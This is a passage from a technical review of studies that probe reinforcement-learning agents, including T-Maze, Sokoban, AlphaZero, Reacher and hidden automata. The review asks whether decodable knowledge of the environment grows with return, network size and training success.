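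The sign accounts for at most one of the five bits, so the successful networks must have stored at least four bits about the agent's position. That is as much information as it takes to identify which of sixteen equal stretches of the corridor the agent is in, and none of it helps the agent choose an action.

To predict the Q-function, the network needs to know how far it has walked, because the best achievable return rises from 1.46 at the start of the corridor to 4 at the crossroads, where the treasure is closer and discounted less. Lambrechts and colleagues note that the Q-function generally requires a richer summary of the history than the optimal policy does. The floor of 5 bits may therefore come mainly from the training objective, and an algorithm that learned a policy without estimating values might reach the same return with much less information. Lambrechts and colleagues expected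 similar results from other learning algorithms, including those that train a policy directly, but left the test to future work.

The floor also applies to total information, so a network could reach it by encoding position alone, without the sign. A network that earned the full return without encoding the sign would contradict the theory, and measuring the sign separately would have shown whether any network did.

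### Losing what is irrelevant

Training might make everything in a network easier to recover, whether or not the agent needs it. To test this, Lambrechts and colleagues added one or four irrelevant variables to the T-Maze and Mountain Hike. Each variable changes at every step by a random draw from a normal distribution, and the agent receives a noisy reading of it. The variables affect neither the rewards nor the rest of the environment. A network could track them by combining past readings, as it does to track the agent's position on the mountain, but this would not increase the agent's return.

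As training went on, information about the relevant variables rose and information about the irrelevant ones generally fell. This supports the graded regulator claim better than the rise alone would, because a general improvement in the network would have raised both. In the T-Maze with four irrelevant variables, the GRU's memory vector still held more information about those variables than about the maze after training, because there was more to know about them. A measure of total information would therefore have combined a rising quantity with a larger falling one.

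The failures fit the same pattern. With four irrelevant variables, the BRC did not reach a high return in the T-Maze, and its information about the maze did not increase. With only one irrelevant variable, it did not lose its information about that variable. Lambrechts and colleagues suggest that this inability to separate relevant from irrelevant information might explain the poor return. The reverse is also possible, since a network that never learns to earn reward gets little training signal about which inputs matter.

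In the T-Maze, information about the maze kept rising and information about the added variables kept falling long after the GRU had reached the optimal policy. Return could not improve any further by then, so better control can't explain these late changes. The network was probably still refining its Q-function estimates, which can become more accurate even after they rank the actions correctly and the agent behaves optimally.

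### Place, landmark and route

Navigation agents show a similar late growth, along with two other patterns. In *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2024) trained agents to find an invisible target at the end of a corridor along the top of a square arena. A pink wall, the most visible landmark, blocked a shortcut into the corridor. In each episode, the wall was missing, and the shortcut open, with a probability p that was fixed for each agent. Each agent sensed the distance and colour of the surrounding walls along twelve lines of sight and had a recurrent layer of 64 units for memory.

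Liu and Borisyuk tested frozen copies of each agent at 36 checkpoints, always from the same fifty starting positions, once with the shortcut open and once with it closed. They did not fit probes. They calculated three scores directly from the activations of the recurrent layer:

- The place score measures how consistently each unit responds within small neighbourhoods of the arena.
- The landmark score measures how much a unit's map of activity changes when the pink wall disappears.
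- The route score measures how far apart the layer's activations are when the agent is on its way to the shortcut and when it is on its way to the long way round, although many of the positions are similar.

The place score improved sharply at the start of training and then levelled off. The agents' basic navigation, measured by their speed when the shortcut was closed, improved along with it, but their use of the open shortcut kept improving long afterwards. One would expect this if knowledge of place is necessary but not sufficient for using the shortcut.

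The landmark score first fell in most agents while their basic navigation was improving. Liu and Borisyuk suggest that the networks initially represent location at the expense of other information. Early scores depended mostly on how often an agent had seen the pink wall, so the fall was smaller in agents with a low p, which saw it more often. These agents had the highest landmark scores early in training but used the shortcut least. Later scores depended mostly on whether an agent had learned to use what it saw. Agents with a high p learned to use the shortcut almost every time it was open, and their landmark scores overtook those of the others. The relation between landmark score and shortcut use could therefore be negative or positive, depending on the checkpoint at which the agents were compared.

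The route score rose throughout training. In agents with p = 0.8, it kept rising after they began taking the open shortcut about 90% of the time. This may be because the agents' behaviour had changed what they saw. A good agent goes to the shortcut only when the pink wall is absent, so the activations in the two groups would differ simply because only one group includes the wall.

Liu and Borisyuk tested this by replaying the actions of one agent, which used the shortcut about 60% of the time, through the networks of all the others, so that every network received the same observations at every checkpoint. The route score still rose during training, so the networks themselves had changed. But the differences between agents with different values of p shrank or disappeared, which suggests that behaviour had contributed to the original scores. An agent replaying another agent's actions isn't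 carrying out its own plan, so a high score in this test shows that its network distinguishes the two kinds of journey, but not necessarily that it represents a plan for where to go.

### Reading an agent's plans in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) probes an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. It has no built-in game model or search procedure. Its three recurrent layers keep 32 numbers for each square of the board and update them three times before every move. After 250 million moves of training, it solves 97.3% of new puzzles.

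The agent sees the whole board, so Bush and colleagues probed for what would happen later in the episode rather than for hidden parts of the environment state. For each square, one probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and another predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Both can also predict "never". Each probe takes as input only the 32 numbers for that square.

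Plain accuracy would be misleading because the right answer for box pushes is "never" on about 90% of squares, so Bush and colleagues used the macro F1 score. For each of the five answers, this score combines the share of the probe's predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and then averages the results. Always answering "never" would score about 0.19 for the boxes. The final-layer scores they report average 0.87 for the boxes and 0.85 for the agent's own path, compared with about 0.25 and 0.23 for the same kind of probe applied to the raw board.

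To see when these plans appear, Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every million moves for the first 50 million and trained new probes on each one. They compared the probe scores with a behavioural sign of planning, which was how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty puzzles the agent solved when it had to stand still for five steps before moving. An agent that is thinking ahead can use those steps to improve its plan. Probe scores rose mostly early in training, over the same period in which the agent began to benefit from the pause. The agent benefited reliably only once the plans in its final layer were well developed. After 50 million moves, the probe scores were still somewhat below their final level, so the plans continued to improve slowly.

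Bush and colleagues decoded the plan at each of the fifteen updates during the pause. In the trained agent, the plan became more accurate from one update to the next. Across checkpoints, the pause helped the agent solve more additional puzzles when the decoded plan also improved more during the pause.

Decodability and planning emerged together in this agent, with a hint that decodable plans came first. But all of these checkpoints come from one agent in one training run, so the two could correlate simply because both increase during training. The probe's task also changes. Early in training, the agent moves erratically, and nothing in its network could predict its path well. As it becomes more purposeful, its future moves become easier to predict, and this alone would raise the probe's scores. Fitting a probe to the raw board at every checkpoint would show how much of the increase comes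 from this.

Interventions on the trained agent give stronger evidence that it uses these plans. Bush and colleagues took the 32 weights that a probe had learned for an answer such as "left" and added them to the agent's activations for chosen squares. In puzzles with a short route and a long one, they tried to make the agent take the long one. This worked for the agent's own path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% when they added random numbers of similar size. For the path of a box, it worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random numbers. In another set of puzzles, which the agent could not solve without a pause, similar changes enabled it to solve some immediately. Because they intervened on the fully trained agent, the results do not show when in training it began to rely on its plans.

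Bush and colleagues also tried to predict the agent's actions a fixed number of steps ahead, from one to ten. Those probes used all the activations in a layer but did only modestly better than probes of the raw board. The agent apparently stores which way it will cross each square rather than a numbered list of moves. A low score can therefore mean that the experimenter chose the wrong thing to look for. If Bush and colleagues had looked only for the numbered list, they might have concluded that a highly competent agent had hardly any plan to decode.

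### AlphaZero's chess concepts

The earlier work on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, covers a much larger range of skill, from random play to far beyond human level. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an expected result. The search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations and compute better move probabilities. AlphaZero plays against itself, and training adjusts the network to match the search's probabilities and the game results.

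McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, fitted linear probes to every layer of the network at many points during a million training steps. As in Sokoban, the whole board is visible, so they probed for concepts that a player works out from the position, such as whether a piece is under threat. They took many of the definitions from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with a hand-written evaluation formula. They used the same positions, from a database of human games, for every checkpoint. This is off-policy probing, so the scores could not change merely because AlphaZero had begun to reach different positions. For yes-or-no concepts, the probes had equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and their scores ran from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect accuracy, which makes them the same as recovery.

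Many concepts were hard to decode until about 32,000 steps, after which their scores rose quickly. AlphaZero's choice of opening moves changed at nearly the same time. For the first 25,000 steps, the network gave all opening moves similar probabilities. By 60,000 steps, the combined probability of four standard replies to the king's pawn opening had risen from 20% to 80%. This shift is more direct evidence of a change in behaviour than of a gain in strength, because separate training runs came to prefer different replies to the same opening.

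Matches between checkpoints measure playing strength directly. The 32,000-step version won all 100 games against the 16,000-step version. The 64,000-step version beat the 32,000-step version 79 times and lost once, and the 128,000-step version beat the 64,000-step version 52 times and lost 8 times. The largest gain, between 16,000 and 32,000 steps, came just as the concepts were becoming decodable, but there are too few versions to tell whether the gain or the decodability came first. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the co-authors, studied these games before seeing the other results. He found that the 16,000-step version valued the pieces only crudely, the 32,000-step version valued them soundly, and the later versions improved mainly in judging attacks on the king.

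McGrath and colleagues also estimated how closely the network's evaluation of a position followed each concept. Material, the count of pieces, had a detectable influence after 2,000 steps and gained most of its importance between 10,000 and 30,000. King safety, threats and mobility became important from about 32,000 steps. Material therefore became important before the change in openings, and the subtler concepts did so at about the same time as that change. This order is plausible because a player who doesn't know what the pieces are worth can't make much use of mobility. But it is based on averages over many positions, and McGrath and colleagues note that such methods show correlation, not causation.

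Some scores fell as AlphaZero became stronger. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to decode and then harder again, and after 100,000 steps its measure of material became harder to decode from the later layers. This would be evidence against the graded regulator claim if that claim were about human concepts. But Stockfish's formulas are approximations that programmers wrote to suit its search, and a stronger network may have replaced them with something more accurate, from which the old formulas are harder to decode. The T-Maze doesn't have this problem, because the treasure's side is a fact about the environment and is equally relevant at every level of skill.

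### When search comes first

In a study of the board game Hex, competence came before decodability. Players take turns filling cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Beginners learn standard patterns such as the bridge, two pieces that can be joined in either of two ways, so the opponent can't block both. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, looked for nine such concepts at 21 checkpoints of an AlphaZero agent on a 9×9 board.

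Lovering and colleagues measured each concept in two ways. First, they trained linear probes to predict whether a pattern was present on an artificial board. As a baseline, they trained probes on boards whose cells were all rearranged in the same fixed way, which preserves the information but destroys its meaning in Hex. They subtracted the baseline accuracy from that of the original probes. Second, they built 100 test positions for each concept. For most concepts, the agent wins such a position if it uses the pattern correctly and loses if it doesn't. The results measure competence at the concept itself, which is closer to what the theorems describe than an overall win rate.

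The tree search began to pass these tests before the network could pass them without search, and it also used the concepts before the network's activations encoded them. AlphaZero as a whole therefore became competent before the concepts became decodable. This is because the search can discover that a bridge is safe by playing out the opponent's replies, even if the network has never learned the pattern. The network then learns to imitate the search's choices and gradually comes to recognise the pattern without playing it out.

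This would be a counterexample to the graded regulator claim only if the network were the whole agent. The agent also uses a search, which applies the exact rules of the game and computes what is needed for each move in a tree of positions that probing the network does not reveal. A fair test of the claim on such a system requires either probing both the network and the search or switching the search off. In Hex, Lovering and colleagues found that probe results were consistently related to the results of behavioural tests, but they did not check whether the agent misplays the boards on which a probe fails to find the pattern.

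Their tests also show that whether probe accuracy appears to rise before competence can depend on how strictly competence is measured. The agent's results improved about halfway through training, and for the bridge it became able to win at about 60%. Well before that, it had begun to favour the correct move more strongly, but did not yet choose it often enough to win. A probe score that rose during this period would appear to rise before competence on a pass-or-fail test, but alongside it on a measure of how strongly the agent favours the correct move.

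## Do larger networks hold a more accurate model?

When networks of different sizes get the same amount of training, differences in training time can't explain any correlation between their return and the accuracy of their model of the environment. The largest experiment of this kind found an almost perfect rank correlation between the two, but its design doesn't show how much of this is due to size alone. In other experiments, increasing network size kept improving the internal representation after it had stopped improving performance.

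### Working backwards from an agent's values

Letcher and colleagues trained agents that see the whole environment state to learn a Q-function for several goals at once. Like Richens and colleagues, they looked for the transition probabilities, but extracted them from the agent's Q-values rather than its choices.

Q-values don't always determine the transitions. In a maze where only the exit gives a reward, the value of a cell depends only on its distance from the exit. If two cells are both five steps away, they have the same value, so you can't tell from the Q-values which of the two an action leads to. A second goal elsewhere helps, because the two cells are probably at different distances from it.

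Values and transitions are linked by the Bellman equation. For a state s, an action a and a goal g,

Q(s, a, g) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s′, g) + d V(s′, g)],

where r is the reward for arriving in s′, V is the value of continuing from there, and d is the discount per step. Ordinary Q-learning takes the transitions from the environment and adjusts the values until the two sides agree. *P-learning*, the method that Letcher and colleagues introduced, holds the values fixed and adjusts the transitions:

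1. Freeze the trained agent, and keep its Q-function, its policy and the reward for each goal.
2. Create a second network, the candidate model, which predicts the next state from a state and an action.
3. Pick a state, an action and a goal, and let the candidate model predict the next state.
4. Add the reward in the predicted state to its discounted value according to the agent, and compare the sum with the agent's Q-value for the original state and action.
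5. Adjust the candidate model to shrink the squared difference, and repeat from step 3.

None of these steps uses the environment, so anything the candidate model gets right must come from the agent or from the model's starting guess.

When the number of states is finite, the Bellman equation becomes a set of linear equations for each state and action:

MP = Q.

Here P lists the unknown probabilities of the next states, and Q lists the agent's Q-values, one per goal. M is a table with a row for each goal and a column for each next state, and its entries are the bracketed terms of the Bellman equation.

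Suppose an action can lead to A, B or C, which are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 for the first goal, and the agent's Q-value for that goal is 0.5. The action might always lead to B, or it might lead to A half the time and C the other half. For a second goal, B is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. A Q-value of 1 for this goal means the action always leads to B, and a Q-value of 0 means it never does.

Letcher and colleagues proved that with at least as many goals as states, the equations have a unique solution for almost every choice of rewards. In a deterministic environment, one goal is almost always enough, because P-learning only has to find the one next state whose value fits. P-learning keeps its initial estimate for any part of the model that the goals don't determine.

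In practice, fewer goals may be enough. One test used a grid of 68 cells, four of which teleported the agent at random into another room. With 20 goals, policies planned inside the extracted model came within about 0.1% of the best return on goals outside the training set.

Trained agents have inexact Q-values, and Letcher and colleagues bounded the effect on the extracted model. Let ε be the largest total error in the Q-values for any state and action, summed over the goals, and let A be the number of actions. If the equations have at most one solution, the total error in the extracted probabilities for any state and action is at most

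‖M⁺‖ × (1 + dA) × ε.

The pseudo-inverse of M, written M⁺, solves the equations, and ‖M⁺‖ is large when the goals barely distinguish some states from others. Errors enter through the Q-values on the right-hand side and also through the values inside M, which accounts for the term dA. No extraction method can guarantee an error below (1 + d)ε/2, so the worst-case error grows in proportion to ε.

The bound is easiest to evaluate when every state is a goal and the agent follows the same policy for every goal. It is then at most 4ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.04 for ε = 0.01 and 0.5 for ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.25 this reaches 2, the largest possible distance between two probability distributions, so it no longer limits how far apart they can be.

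The bound guarantees a more accurate model as the Q-values become more accurate, not as return increases. An agent whose Q-values are badly wrong but in the right order would still earn the best possible return, and the bound would guarantee nothing about its model. In a deterministic environment with finitely many states, once ε falls below a certain threshold, P-learning recovers every transition exactly, so more accurate Q-values can't improve the model any further.

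### Forty-two architectures on one task

The main experiment used Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The state consists of the joint angles and their velocities, and the angles determine where the fingertip is. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to bring the fingertip close to one of four points left of, right of, above and below the arm's base, at half its full reach. Reacher's states are continuous, and for rewards of this type the uniqueness theorem requires goals that cover the whole state space, including the velocities. Four goals fall far short of that, so the theory gives no guarantee for this experiment.

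They combined depths of one to six layers with seven widths, from 32 to 2,048 units per layer. The smallest network has under a thousand weights and the largest about 21 million. They trained each of the 42 combinations with ten seeds for ten million steps. They measured the agent's return and the error of its extracted model at 20 checkpoints in each of the 420 runs.

They also used the extracted models to plan for three goals that the agents had never trained on: a point twice as far from the base as any training goal, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of joint velocities. No training reward had depended directly on velocity. For a network with six layers of 2,048 units, policies planned entirely inside the extracted model were nearly optimal on all three.

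At the end of training, the correlations across the 42 architectures were as follows, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Quantities compared | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| Return and model error | −0.98 (−0.99 to −0.95) | −0.82 (−0.88 to −0.76) |
| Return and planned return on unseen goals | 0.95 (0.89 to 0.97) | 0.95 (0.92 to 0.97) |
| Model error and planned return on unseen goals | −0.96 (−0.98 to −0.91) | −0.82 (−0.88 to −0.77) |

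Ranking the architectures by return gives almost the same order as ranking them by model accuracy. The Pearson correlation between the two measures is weaker than the rank correlation, which indicates a curved relation in which equal gains in return go with unequal reductions in error.

Return and model accuracy also moved together during training, both in four-layer networks of different widths and in networks of different depths with 512 units per layer. Across all 42 architectures, the correlation was strong throughout training.

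### How much of the correlation comes from the method?

Both measurements come from the same Q-values, which the agent uses to choose its actions and P-learning uses to extract the model. Training and P-learning also reduce the same quantity, the mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation. Training reduces it under the real transitions, and P-learning then searches for the transitions that make it smallest. If a network fits the equation well under the real transitions, P-learning will tend to find those transitions, and the agent will usually have a good policy. Larger networks may simply fit the equation better, which would improve both measurements.

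Letcher and colleagues partly answer this objection. For the network with six layers of 2,048 units, the Q-values had a normalised error of 0.57 against the true values, while the extracted model's was 0.00012. If the model merely reflected the quality of the Q-values, one might expect it to be about as inaccurate as they were.

But P-learning needs Q-values that are consistent with one another, which is a weaker requirement than accuracy. Suppose all the agent's values were half their correct size. Away from the goal, where there is no reward, each Q-value would still equal the discount times the value of the correct next state, so P-learning could still recover the right transitions. The gap between 0.57 and 0.00012 shows that the model doesn't depend on accurate Q-values, but it doesn't show that the network produces the model and the policy independently.

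The two errors also concern different things. An arm moves only slightly in one step, so predicting no change is already a good prediction. The candidate model in Reacher starts very close to that prediction because it predicts a small change and adds it to the current state.

In MountainCar, another task in the paper, the car's position ranges over 1.8 units and its speed never exceeds 0.07 units per step. If the normalisation divides by the variance of the position, a model in which the car never moves would have a position error of about 0.006 over states drawn evenly from these ranges. Letcher and colleagues report 0.0067 for their extracted model. An error this small therefore means little unless it is compared with that of the no-movement model, just as probe accuracy needs to be compared with the majority share.

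The planned policies are better evidence, because a planner cannot use a model in which nothing moves to choose between actions. The missing baseline does not weaken the correlation of −0.98. Every architecture went through the same extraction procedure with the same kind of starting guess, so differences in model error between architectures must come from the agents.

The correlation of −0.98 between return and model error does not establish whether the two are related once size is held constant. Each of the 42 points is an architecture averaged over ten seeds, and the networks differ in size by a factor of more than 20,000. Suppose some measure of capacity had a correlation of 0.99 with return and −0.99 with model error. Return and model error would then have a correlation of −0.98 without any further connection between them. If the correlations with capacity were instead 0.95 and −0.95,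 a correlation of about −0.8 between return and model error would remain after controlling for capacity. The 420 individual runs could distinguish these cases by showing whether, within each architecture, the seeds with higher returns also have more accurate models.

Tasks on which larger networks do not get higher returns would also help separate the effects of size and return. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two examples, both using PPO, a common algorithm that trains a policy directly. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, larger networks sometimes did worse than smaller ones, and on Humanoid the return was nearly the same at every size. These agents were trained without an additional objective of predicting what comes next. If their internal models still improved with size, size would be the better explanation for the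 Reacher result, and if they did not, return would be the better explanation.

Reacher also doesn't require memory, and Letcher and colleagues list partial observation as a limitation of their work. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) reports that a simulated walker that observed only velocities earned higher return with wider networks, though the gains shrank as width increased. It is unclear from return alone whether the wider networks tracked the walker's unseen position better or made better use of what they tracked.

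### Better representations without better performance

In a sorting task, the internal representation kept improving well after performance had levelled off. Bhalla, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, trained 475 small transformers with PPO to sort lists of six or eight numbers by swapping neighbours. An agent received a reward of 1 for the swap that completed the sort and a penalty of 0.001 for each of the others. The numbers reached the network as arbitrary symbols, so it had to learn their order from the reward. The researchers varied the embedding dimension, the number of values the network uses to represent each symbol, from 2 to 128.

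Bhalla and colleagues used attention weights instead of a probe. A transformer gives each symbol in its input an attention weight, and in most of these agents the weights roughly followed the order of the numbers, so they counted the share of pairs that the weights put in the right order. That share would be 50% by chance.

After ten million training steps on lists of six, the share of correct swaps levelled off near 100% at an embedding dimension of about 6. The ordering score kept rising until a dimension of about 30, where it reached 87% (0.74 when rescaled in the same way as recovery). On lists of eight, the ordering score levelled off at 78% (0.56 rescaled) among agents with near-perfect accuracy.

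The smallest accurate networks sorted almost perfectly, although their ordering scores were near chance. These low scores don't by themselves contradict the graded regulator claim, because a network that always chooses a correct swap must contain the order somewhere. If a list is sorted except that 3 and 4 have changed places, only one swap is correct, and the agent can't reliably choose it without distinguishing 3 from 4 in the right direction. The same holds for every other consecutive pair. The small networks must therefore have held ordering information outside the attention weights or in a form the score didn't capture. For example, a network whose weights ran exactly backwards would score 0, although the order would be just as easy to read.

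Greater width seems to have made the order appear more consistently where Bhalla and colleagues looked, which doesn't mean it gave the networks knowledge they had lacked. Their comparison also separates size from performance better than the Reacher sweep does, because it includes many networks that sorted equally well. Among those, larger networks had better ordering scores.

*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (2023) found the same pattern in a task with hidden information. The study trained recurrent networks to estimate future reward in an environment with 25 states. Networks with only two units did this about as well as a model given the exact belief, but beliefs and true states were much harder to decode from them. Decoding was fully successful only when the network had enough units. The study concluded that estimating value does not require a belief-like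 representation.

This result is a reason not to infer a belief from every good value estimate, but it is weaker evidence about control, because these networks only predicted reward and did not choose actions. Part of the effect also comes from the small number of units the probe reads. A belief over 25 states has 24 free numbers, and a linear probe of two units can vary its prediction in only two directions, so it would fit most beliefs poorly however well the network had trained. More generally, a linear probe can do better on wider activations even when the network has learned nothing more about the environment.

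### Larger language models and longer counts

Evidence from language models tracking a hidden counter suggests the opposite. In a preliminary extension of his main experiments, Allchin tested four Qwen2.5 language models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each model read a text record of symbols. The hidden state was the remainder when the binary number so far was divided by 3, 5 or 7, so the counter had 3, 5 or 7 states. Allchin fine-tuned each model to predict the state by training a small set of added weights, using the true state as the correct answer.

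The scores below are recoveries on new episodes, calculated from accuracy averaged over the states with equal weight. The horizon is the number of symbols in the record.

| Counter | Model size | Horizon 8 | Horizon 16 | Horizon 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 states | 1.5 billion | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 3 states | 14 billion | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 5 states | 1.5 billion | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 5 states | 14 billion | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
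| 7 states | 1.5 billion | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 7 states | 14 billion | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

At horizon 24, recovery differed by at most 0.04 between the smallest and largest models, and the two intermediate sizes fell within the same range. Lengthening the record from 8 symbols to 24 lowered recovery by 0.26 to 0.45, so record length mattered far more than a ninefold increase in parameters.

The comparison is less clear at horizon 16, where the largest model leads by 0.09 on the three-state counter and by 0.13 on the five-state counter. Allchin made only one run for each combination of model, counter and horizon, so these leads could be due to chance. Single runs were unstable on a two-state counter, where the 14-billion-parameter model had a recovery of 0.30 at horizon 16 but 0.64 at the harder horizon 24, so he left that counter out of the size comparison.

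These results also show only how much of the state each model could learn to report after one modest round of supervised fine-tuning. They are lower limits on what the model could represent, and they don't show what an agent of that size would learn from reward. Allchin describes the experiment as "a transfer check, not a scaling result". It doesn't contradict the Reacher sweep, in which networks learned from reward and never had to remember anything, but it is a reason not to assume that more parameters will make a long hidden count easier to decode.

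### Models trained to predict

Models that learn to predict an environment without acting in it cover a wider range of sizes. Comparing them can show whether size helps a network represent an environment, but not whether reward leads it to do so. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) compared five video models of a ball game, ranging from 100 million to 5 billion parameters, that were trained on the same data with the same procedure. The error of a linear probe for the ball's position fell with each increase in size, but by less beyond 2.5 billion parameters.

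*Co-Evolving Latent Action World Models* (2025) trains a video model together with a second network that infers which action took place between two frames. As the video model gained layers, the error of a linear probe on the second network fell. Wider activations in the video model can't explain this directly, since the probe did not read them. The larger video model apparently gave the second network a better training signal.

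How much size helps depends on the environment. *From Word to World* (2025) trained language models to predict what happens next in text-based environments, and measured the accuracy of those predictions directly instead of fitting a probe. Accuracy nearly levelled off at 1.5 billion parameters in structured environments, but kept improving with size in open-ended ones. A correlation across sizes therefore depends partly on which sizes the experimenter includes. If every network is already large enough for the task, they will differ little in performance or model accuracy, and the remaining differences may be mostly noise. The Reacher sweep started with a single layer of 32 units, and its correlation might have been much weaker without the smaller networks.

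## Do successful and failed runs differ in what can be decoded?

Comparing seeds of one recipe keeps network size, algorithm and training time equal, so none of these can explain why a probe decodes more from a run that learns the task than from one that doesn't. Very few researchers have published such a comparison. Allchin provides the closest large body of evidence, measuring return and decodability in the same runs while varying the optimiser, the training budget and the task. Most of his results are averages over seeds, so they mainly show what happens when a whole training recipe succeeds or fails.

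### Steering a hidden automaton

Allchin's tasks use finite automata, machines with a few states that change state with each symbol they receive. At each step of an episode, the agent chooses the symbol with probability 0.5; otherwise, the environment draws one at random. The agent sees every symbol, whether it controls the current step, and how many steps remain, but never the machine's state. It receives a reward of 1 if the machine finishes in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

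In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the machine's two states record whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The agent wins if the final count is even. The symbols determine the state exactly, so the agent only has to keep count and never has to weigh up several possible states.

Because Allchin knows the automaton, he can calculate the best achievable return by working backwards from the end. Let V(q, r) be the best chance of winning from state q with r steps left. V(q, 0) is 1 for an accepting state and 0 for any other, and for earlier steps

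V(q, r) = c × maxₐ V(q·a, r − 1) + (1 − c) × meanₐ V(q·a, r − 1),

where q·a is the state that follows q after symbol a, and c is the probability that the agent controls a step.

For parity, when one step is left, an agent in control can always finish on an even count, and a random symbol does so half the time. Both states are therefore worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Earlier states are also worth 0.75, because every state that could come next is worth 0.75. The best agent therefore wins 75% of episodes at any length, and random play wins 50%. Allchin reports return as a fraction of the best achievable, so random play scores 0.50/0.75 = 0.67.

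The same arithmetic shows how much information about the state a parity agent needs. When the environment draws the last symbol, the agent wins half the time whatever it did before. An agent with return R must therefore finish on an even count in a fraction 1.5R − 0.5 of the episodes where it controls the last step. That fraction is 50% for R = 0.67, 70% for R = 0.80 and 100% for R = 1. An agent that isn't counting can't do much better than 50%, so a higher return on this task requires more information about the state. Experiments can test whether a linear probe finds that information, and whether the same holds for tasks that allow shortcuts.

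A low probe score could also mean that the network cannot hold the state. Allchin checked this by using supervised learning to train the same kind of network, a GRU with 128 units, to predict the true state on random sequences. It reached an accuracy of 1.00, even on sequences four times longer than those in training. So when a GRU agent trained by reward fails to encode the state, the cause must be the learning. A plain transformer scored 0.54 on the long parity sequences, close to guessing. Allchin also discarded tasks that random play already solves, such as producing a sequence that contains 0010 somewhere.

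### A stronger optimiser raises both measures

Allchin trained his first agents with A2C, an algorithm that makes an action more likely if the reward that followed was higher than the network predicted. Their returns matched random play, and their probe accuracy was at chance. Before trying anything else, he wrote down two possible explanations: A2C was too weak, or a single reward at the end of an episode can't teach an agent to track a hidden state.

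To separate the explanations, he compared A2C with PPO, which reuses each batch of experience several times and limits how far each update can change the policy. He tested each optimiser with two ways of assigning credit. *Broadcast* credit gives every action in the episode the full final reward, and *discounted* credit gives less to actions further from the end. The table shows averages over five seeds, with 95% confidence intervals.

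| Optimiser and credit | Parity return | Parity probe gap | Mod 3 return | Mod 3 probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, broadcast | 0.66 ± 0.04 | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.51 ± 0.02 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |
| A2C, discounted | 0.65 ± 0.07 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.66 ± 0.18 | 0.15 ± 0.12 |
| PPO, broadcast | 0.79 ± 0.14 | 0.13 ± 0.09 | 0.96 ± 0.08 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| PPO, discounted | 0.80 ± 0.11 | 0.20 ± 0.11 | 0.80 ± 0.18 | 0.21 ± 0.12 |

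In the mod 3 task, the symbols are the digits of a binary number, and the agent wins if the number is divisible by 3. Random play scores 0.48. Ranking the four recipes by return on mod 3 gives the same order as ranking them by probe gap. On parity, the two rankings differ only in the order of the two A2C recipes, neither of which learned anything. PPO raised both return and probe gap more than the change of credit did, so Allchin concluded that the optimiser had been the main problem.

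The intervals are wide enough that individual seeds could differ greatly. For example, if two seeds of PPO with broadcast credit on parity had a return of 1.0 and three scored the same as random play, the average and interval would be almost the same as those in the table.

The probe gaps also understate how well the best recipes did. An agent that steers towards divisibility by 3 whenever it can keeps the machine in the accepting state for 69% of steps. Always guessing that state would be right 69% of the time, so the gap could be at most 0.31. The gap of 0.34 in the table means that the most common state took up at most 66% of steps, so recovery was between 0.51 and 1. The upper end is more likely, since agents that Allchin trained directly to predict the state reached a gap of only 0.36.

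### More training and larger counters

To test whether A2C had needed more training, Allchin ran it for five times as long, with ten seeds. On mod 3, return rose from 0.51 to 0.95 and the probe gap from 0.02 to 0.34, so the earlier failure there was due to too little training. On parity, return stayed at 0.67 and the probe gap at 0.02.

In the training studies, return and decodability might both have risen simply because training went on. The parity runs are a useful control for this. Agents in those runs never learned to control the machine, and the state was as hard to decode after five times as much training. On mod 3, where agents did learn, return and decodability rose together.

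Allchin then trained PPO agents on counters with between 2 and 11 states, again with five seeds each. The last column of the table shows the probe gap as a fraction of the gap for agents trained directly to predict the state.

| States | Return | Probe gap | Share of reference gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 0.26 ± 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.94 ± 0.02 | 0.36 ± 0.03 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.72 ± 0.25 | 0.24 ± 0.16 | 0.52 |
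| 7 | 0.65 ± 0.27 | 0.30 ± 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.75 ± 0.17 | 0.33 ± 0.09 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 0.46 ± 0.13 | 0.19 ± 0.07 | 0.31 |

The two-state counter is easier than parity because a binary number is even whenever its last digit is 0, so the agent doesn't have to count. An agent that always chooses 0 keeps this machine in the accepting state 75% of the time, so its probe gap can't exceed 0.25. This explains why the most successful agents in the table have one of the lower gaps. Across the six counters, return has a Spearman correlation of 0.54 with the raw probe gap and 0.77 with the share of the reference gap.

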